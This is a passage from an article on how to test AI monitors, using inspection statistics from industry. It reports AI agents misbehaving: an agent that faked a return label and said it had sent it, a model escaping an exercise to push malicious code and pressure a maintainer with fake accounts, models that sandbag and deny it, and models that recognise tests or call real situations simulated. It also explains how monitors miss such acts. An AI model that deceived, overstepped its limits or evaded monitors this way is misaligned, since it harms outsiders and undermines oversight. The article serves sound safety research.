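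4. **Test old and new types.** Engineers recalibrate the threshold and run both versions on the same flaws. Suppose the old version finds 285 of 300 and the new one finds 288. The new version could still miss nine flaws that the old one found, while finding 12 that the old one missed. If all nine are hairline cracks, the update has made the system more dangerous despite the better total. The new type needs its own result as well, for example from the 29-flaw test described earlier.

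5. **Requalify.** The qualification body receives the new evidence and runs another blind trial. Now that someone has found the defect, the plant or factory can specify it, so ENIQ's bar on qualifying inspections for unspecified defects no longer applies to it. Until the new certificate arrives, the old version can go on looking for the defects it was approved to find, but parts that might have the new one need the other inspection method or have to wait.

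Edits to a memory bank should also go through the last two steps, even though each edit takes only a moment. A factory could collect the edits and submit them together as one new version.

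## Applying inspection standards to AI monitors of other AI systems

Companies now use AI systems called agents for tasks that last for hours and include running commands, sending messages and filling in web forms. People rarely review everything an agent does. An AI monitor is a model or classifier that checks another AI system's work for misbehaviour, such as lying to the user or breaking into someone's computer. Much of what engineers know about inspecting parts applies to these monitors, but agents differ from fan hubs in ways that make some tests less trustworthy and others far cheaper.

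### What a monitor reads

Many monitors are language models that read an agent's messages and actions. Some also read its chain of thought, the working notes that many models write before they act. The monitor returns a score, such as a suspicion rating from 0 to 100, and a score above a set threshold triggers an alarm.

A probe reads activations instead, which are the numbers that the monitored model computes internally as it processes each word. The simplest probe calculates

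score = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the list of activations at one point in the model, w is a list of weights learned from labelled examples, b is a constant and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. If h were (2, −1), w were (1.5, 0.5) and b were −1, the sum would be 1.5 and the score 0.82. A real h has thousands of numbers. Probes are cheap because the monitored model computes its activations anyway. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, put the saving at about a million times compared with a language-model monitor.

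Some monitors intervene while an AI system is running, and others check transcripts afterward. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, from August 2026, describes both. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, built a classifier that blocks an attempt to escape a test environment before the attempt is carried out, ends the task and alerts a person. The company also ran monitors over transcripts of earlier runs.

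### Most alarms can be false here too

*Reckless Agentic Behavior*, an outside summary of Anthropic's safety document for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that Anthropic's monitors found the model getting round restrictions in less than 0.01% of its responses and being clearly dishonest in less than 0.0002%. These figures give an idea of the base rates, but they leave out anything the monitors missed. At a base rate of 0.01%, the same as in the million-part factory, a monitor with a 95% detection rate and a 1% false-call rate would again have a precision of about 0.94%.

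The base rate can also be high. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a hacking exercise in which Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. The testers had given it internet access and switched off its usual safeguards. At that rate, the same hypothetical monitor would have a precision of 96%.

The false-call rate also depends on the material being inspected. Anthropic trained a pair of filters to block dangerous requests and answers, such as those about chemical weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the filters raised the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points. They wrongly flagged 1.50% of harmless chemistry questions from a general exam, but 26.05% of those from a harder set. A system with a low average false-call rate could therefore still be unusable for a chemist.

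Like a system that inspects parts, an AI monitor can have a high AUROC but a poor detection rate at the threshold in use. McKenzie and colleagues trained probes to recognise "high-stakes" conversations, in which the model's answer could have serious consequences. They trained the probes on artificial conversations and tested them mostly on data from real sources, such as medical notes. Their best probe averaged an AUROC above 95% on the development data. On the test data, it found 43% of high-stakes cases at a 1% false-call rate, compared with 55% for the best language-model monitor.

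Half of the test conversations were high-stakes, and the team had removed ambiguous ones, so real traffic would be harder. The even split also affects the team's proposal for combining the two kinds of monitor, which sends a conversation to the more compute-intensive one if its probe score is close to the median. In a balanced test, the median falls between the scores of high-stakes and low-stakes conversations. If only one conversation in 10,000 were high-stakes, the median would be the score of a typical low-stakes conversation, and the more compute-intensive monitor would mostly check those.

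*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gave agents everyday tasks under pressure, such as a limit on how often they could use a service. One task was to forward a return label, but the label was unreadable. One agent told the user this. Another wrote its own text file under the original name, sent it and reported that it had sent the printable label. The second agent's run got the higher task score.

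A probe with an AUROC of 97.9% caught 56.8% of deceptive runs at a 2% false-call rate but only 18.9% at 1%. A small error in the threshold could therefore eliminate most of the detections. The probe also used the activations of a second model that processed the finished transcript, not those of the agent, so its results may be weak evidence of how well a probe on the agent would do.

### Staged lies and spontaneous ones

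Because real examples of deception are scarce, researchers usually tell a model to lie and train the probe on the result. These instructed lies stand in for real deception, as saw cuts stand in for real cracks in part inspection. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) describes the best-known attempt, by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues in 2025. They trained probes on models instructed to be honest or deceptive, then tested the probes in scenarios where a model deceived without being told to, such as one about insider trading.

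The original study reported that its probe detected at least 96% of lies at a 1% false-call rate. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) repeated the work in *Did you lie?* and found a discrepancy in the published code for setting the threshold. After they corrected it, the detection rate fell to 73.2%, so the probe missed about 27 lies in 100 instead of at most four. AUROC would not have revealed the problem, since it doesn't depend on the threshold.

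Pooling results for instructed and spontaneous lies can hide a much higher miss rate on the spontaneous ones. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) tested a detector on two sizes of the Llama model. Its AUROC for separating instructed lies from truthful answers was 94% for the smaller model and 98% for the larger, but it flagged only 9% of the smaller model's spontaneous lies and 2% of the larger one's. The paper does not treat this as strong evidence that the detector is broken, because the missed lies were subtle. That is reasonable, but a user would still be relying on the detector to find subtle lies.

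Cooney and colleagues tried a third source, models trained to hide something. One model, for example, deliberately does badly on maths questions in English and denies it when asked. The team made 13 such models and used their chains of thought to check that they knew what they were hiding. Detectors that didn't read the chain of thought had achieved a balanced accuracy (the average of the detection rate and the share of honest answers passed) of 81% to 85% on instructed lies. On the new models they scored 50% to 65%, where 50% is no better than guessing. A monitor that read the chain of thought scored 82%, but the researchers had selected models whose secrets were readable there.

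More varied training data may fix part of this. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) assembled 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources and trained larger probes on them. In one test, two models gave the same denial of having a particular hidden goal, but only one was lying, so the text alone could not show which. A probe caught 94% of the lies with a 3% false-call rate. The team says its probes also work well in the setting where Cooney and colleagues found probes ineffective.

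The same probes reached an AUROC of 98.7% at detecting agents that were secretly working on a second task, against 97.7% for the best monitor that read only actions. This is good evidence that probes can match text monitors, but weaker evidence that they would detect spontaneous sabotage, because the researchers had instructed the agents to do the second task.

### Misbehaviour that is missing from the training data

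A probe trained on one type of deception sometimes detects others. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) built probes for separate types of deception and found that the probe trained on a given type was among the three best at detecting it in only 8 of 16 cases. Several types were easy for many of the probes to detect, which suggests that the probes partly respond to something that different types of deception share.

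*The Geometry of Lies* (2026) describes Liars' Bench, a collection of 72,863 lies and honest answers in seven datasets. On a dataset built from questions about hazardous subjects, only a probe trained on the benchmark detected the lies. A good average score on the other datasets would not have revealed the other detectors' failure.

The wording of a test can also give a monitor information it would not have in use. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked the agent a question after each step and read its activations at the answer. In long runs, a general question produced too many false alarms, so they asked whether the agent had worked towards "a hidden side task". That wording describes the defect being tested for, so the monitor might miss an agent that misbehaved in another way.

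Anomaly detection would not need labelled examples of misbehaviour. An engineer would collect activations from ordinary runs and score each new run by its distance from them, as with PatchCore. *The Geometry of Lies* describes a detector that partly follows this approach. It compares questions a model can answer with questions nobody can, so its training needs no examples of lies.

None of the studies described here compares a detector trained only on ordinary activations with a trained probe, so they don't support the claim that anomaly detection has beaten trained classifiers. Anomaly detection may also be harder for a general assistant than for drilled parts, because sound drill holes look much alike, while the assistant's ordinary work includes poems, tax questions and code. A harmless new task could change the activations more than a lie would. The method seems more promising for an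 agent that does one narrow job.

### How the 2026 incidents came to light

On 28 July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, noticed that Claude Mythos 5 had gone beyond its hacking exercise. UK AISI's *Incident Report* states that its security team spotted unusual data transfers leaving its systems. The alert therefore came from network traffic, a different sensor from the transcript. The agent had submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (UK AISI, 2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

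Other discoveries took longer. In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems during exercises that were supposed to have no internet access. One happened in January, but the company didn't find it until August. An earlier scan of about 141,000 transcripts had missed it because the scan left out a group of transcripts from runs that also had internet access, including this one. The equivalent in a factory is a part that skips the inspection station.

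Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first stage looked for signs of internet access and escalated 9.2 million (1.9%) for Claude to review. The search found the same four incidents, which comprised seven runs, and nothing else as severe. Only about one in 1.3 million escalated transcripts belonged to an incident, which was tolerable because software did the reading. But finding four out of four known incidents gives a lower confidence bound of only 47% on the detection rate, and the team knew about all four when it designed the search. The result is reassuring about incidents like those four, but it is much weaker evidence about other kinds.

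The case of the false police tip is harder to interpret. Associated Press' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages when it sent a form about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic told the police 81 days later, on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. The police called the delay unacceptable.

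The delay alone does not show which monitor, if any, should have caught the tip. Perhaps no monitor read that run, or one read it and treated the completed form as a sign that the task was done properly, or one raised an alarm that nobody followed up. Each of these failures needs a different fix, so an incident report is far more useful if it states which one occurred.

Anthropic also tested whether its monitors would have stopped the three break-ins it had studied in depth:

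| Monitor | Result on the three incidents |
| --- | --- |
| Hacking classifiers from Claude Fable 5 | Would have blocked all three |
| Classifiers that block dangerous actions in its coding product | Would have blocked two |
| New monitors that read the chain of thought afterwards | Would have caught all but the Mythos 5 incident |

Even catching three out of three cases shows only that the detection rate is at least 37%, at 95% confidence. Anthropic says its new live monitors catch these behaviours reliably, but it built the monitors after the incidents, so that result resembles a test on flaws the developer has already seen.

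### A model can recognise a test

Unlike a crack, which stays the same size during inspection, an AI model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. This can distort the test results in either direction.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, ran eight models through 100 simulated exercises modelled on the AISI incident. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, the newer Claude Opus 5 did so in 1%, and Opus 5.5 never did. The newer Claude models were also much more likely to mention in their chain of thought that they might be in a test of their conduct, which Mythos 5 did in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say how much of the drop reflects better behaviour.

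The opposite error is also possible. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted the delivery in 32% of runs, but in 89% of runs it wrote that the results it received were fabricated. It might have been more careful if it had believed it was on the real internet.

Anthropic said it left out full scores on one set of extreme scenarios because Claude Haiku 4.5 had recognised them as tests (quoted in Willison, 2025).

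One reply is to make tests more realistic. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, April 2026) describes test runs that models could not reliably distinguish from real deployment. The later results for GPT-6 Astra suggest that a test's realism needs to be rechecked with each new model. Another reply is that models also mistake real situations for tests. Järviniemi and colleagues report that OpenAI found such reasoning in 0.76% of its own internal traffic. Mythos 5 also called the real maintainer a "persona". A model's claim that its situation isn't real is therefore a poor reason to discard a bad result.

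The monitored model may also be able to recognize tests. If it misbehaves only when it detects no sign of one, the staged cases will differ from the real ones in a way that the monitor's builder can't easily measure.

### Misbehaviour has no crack length

A probability-of-detection (POD) curve works because larger cracks are usually easier to find and more dangerous. AI misbehaviour has no agreed scale that tracks both ease of detection and danger. Järviniemi and colleagues divided the attack in their exercises into five stages, from investigating an outsider to delivering malicious code. These stages are a sensible order of seriousness for one kind of attack, though agents did not always go through them in sequence. They could not be used to rank other misbehaviour, such as a false police tip or an invented return label.

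People can also disagree about severity. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which covers sensitive forms that Claude should not have submitted, says the cases had minimal real-world impact. The Philadelphia police stressed that their unsolved cases involve real victims and grieving families. Both can be right, because the paper is describing the consequences of a form and the police were describing its subject.

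Even with an agreed scale, a more harmful lie is not necessarily easier to detect, so an a90/95 for deception would have no clear meaning. The simpler test of 29 hits in 29 trials still works, as long as the builder defines the kind of misbehaviour narrowly and samples cases from it fairly.

The correct label can also be uncertain. An engineer can cut a hub open to check for a crack, but Cooney and colleagues point out that proving a model believes the opposite of what it says is itself a form of lie detection. They found limited evidence that most earlier models trained to lie were actually lying. Labels also contain ordinary mistakes, and Hollinsworth and colleagues estimate that 0.74% of theirs are wrong. If that share of the transcripts labeled "honest" contained lies, a perfect monitor would appear to have a false-call rate of 0.74%, so a test with these labels could not confirm a rate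 of 0.1%.

### When the monitor accepts the model's excuse

The chain-of-thought monitor in Anthropic's table missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's reasoning. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor concluded that nobody was being harmed. Inspecting drill holes does not carry this risk, because a damaged hole does not come with reasoning that could persuade the inspector.

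A monitor may accept the same bad argument as the model it monitors. In the AISI study, every model whose answers the researchers analysed gave at least some invalid reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated. One was that the software project contained an instruction file for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such a file. A monitor built from a related model could easily accept that reason. Two inspection models with the same pretrained features pose a similar risk. The risk also extends to testing, since AISI used Claude Opus 5 to run the simulations and classify the results, and Anthropic used Claude to review Claude's transcripts.

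A monitor that read only the actions, and not the explanations, would avoid this weakness but lose evidence that is often useful. Network logs are even more independent. A builder can also measure the overlap directly by counting the staged cases that the monitor misses and that the monitored model, when asked, fails to recognise as wrong.

Model updates cause a related difficulty. A factory can make the same hub for years, but AI companies replace their models every few months. A new model may misbehave in new ways. For a probe, it is also like a new sensor, because the probe's old weights no longer fit the new activations. Applying ENIQ's frozen-model approach would therefore mean freezing both the monitor and the model it monitors, and a test result should lapse when either changes.

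### What AI testers can do that a factory cannot

Volvo struggled to recreate the Pensacola damage, but AISI could restart the Mythos 5 incident from just before the attack as often as it liked, with simulated tools in place of the internet. Järviniemi and colleagues added clarifications to the model's notes on its earlier work, stating in various ways that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They tested nine different numbers of clarifications, from 0 to 16, and ran 25 trials with each.

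With about four clarifications, Mythos 5's answers to a separate question began to describe the attack as harmful and out of bounds more than half the time. Yet it continued the attack in all 25 trials with 16 clarifications. After the team added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 trials. Experiments like this can show a monitor's builder which evidence affects a model's answers and which affects its actions. Factories can't run the same kind of experiment, because they can't change one fact about a defective part and watch the defect form again.

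Inspectors know that repeated scans of one crack reveal little about other cracks, and these trials all come from one incident. AISI's larger test ran Mythos 5 five times in each of 100 scenarios. If a monitor caught all 500 attacks in a test of that size, a builder who treated them as independent would report a lower bound of 99.4% on its detection rate. Counting only the 100 scenarios gives 97.0%, and that applies only to scenarios written in the same way.

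Another advantage is that a company can run a new monitor over every transcript it has kept, whereas a factory's stored images may not show the defect.

Researchers can also forecast language model behaviors that no test has produced. For each test request, they can estimate the chance of a specified bad response, even when that chance is tiny, from the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) uses the highest of these chances to predict how the risk grows with the number of requests.

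Suppose one request in 1,000 has a one in 10,000 chance of producing the response, and the rest have almost none. A test of 1,000 requests would almost certainly not produce it. Ten million requests of the same mix would include about 10,000 risky ones and produce the response about once on average, with a 63% chance of at least one occurrence. Beyond this arithmetic, the method uses extreme-value statistics, the mathematics of record highs, to estimate how risky the worst request will be in a larger sample than the one tested.

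This eases the testing problem that Butler and Finelli described, but it assumes that future requests will resemble the test requests and that the extreme values will follow the expected pattern. Someone also has to specify the bad response in advance, so the forecast does not cover misbehaviour that nobody has thought of.

### A checklist for a monitor's test report

A reader should be able to find the following in the report:

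1. What the monitor reads (messages, actions, chain of thought, activations or network logs), and which runs it never sees.
2. The exact versions of the monitor and the monitored model, along with the threshold and any question put to the model, all fixed before the test.
3. What an alarm does, who reviews it and how many alarms that person can handle in a day.
4. For each kind of misbehaviour, the number of separate scenarios, the number of runs, the number caught and a lower confidence bound based on the scenarios.
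5. Whether each case was instructed, trained in, spontaneous or taken from a real incident, with a separate detection rate for each source.
6. How the testers decided what counted as misbehaviour, and their estimate of the share of wrong labels.
7. The false-call rate on real traffic at the chosen threshold, with separate figures for difficult but legitimate work such as advanced chemistry.
8. The precision to expect at several plausible base rates.
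9. The worst result when the builder withheld one kind of misbehaviour from training, threshold setting and the wording of any questions.
10. How often the monitored model mentioned a test or simulation, and the results with and without those runs.
11. What the monitor shares with the monitored model and with the model that labelled the test, and which cases a different kind of monitor caught instead.
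12. The results of a random audit of runs that raised no alarm, and for every known incident, the dates on which it happened, someone found it and the company told those affected.
13. Which changes to either model, its tools or its tasks cancel the result and require a new test.
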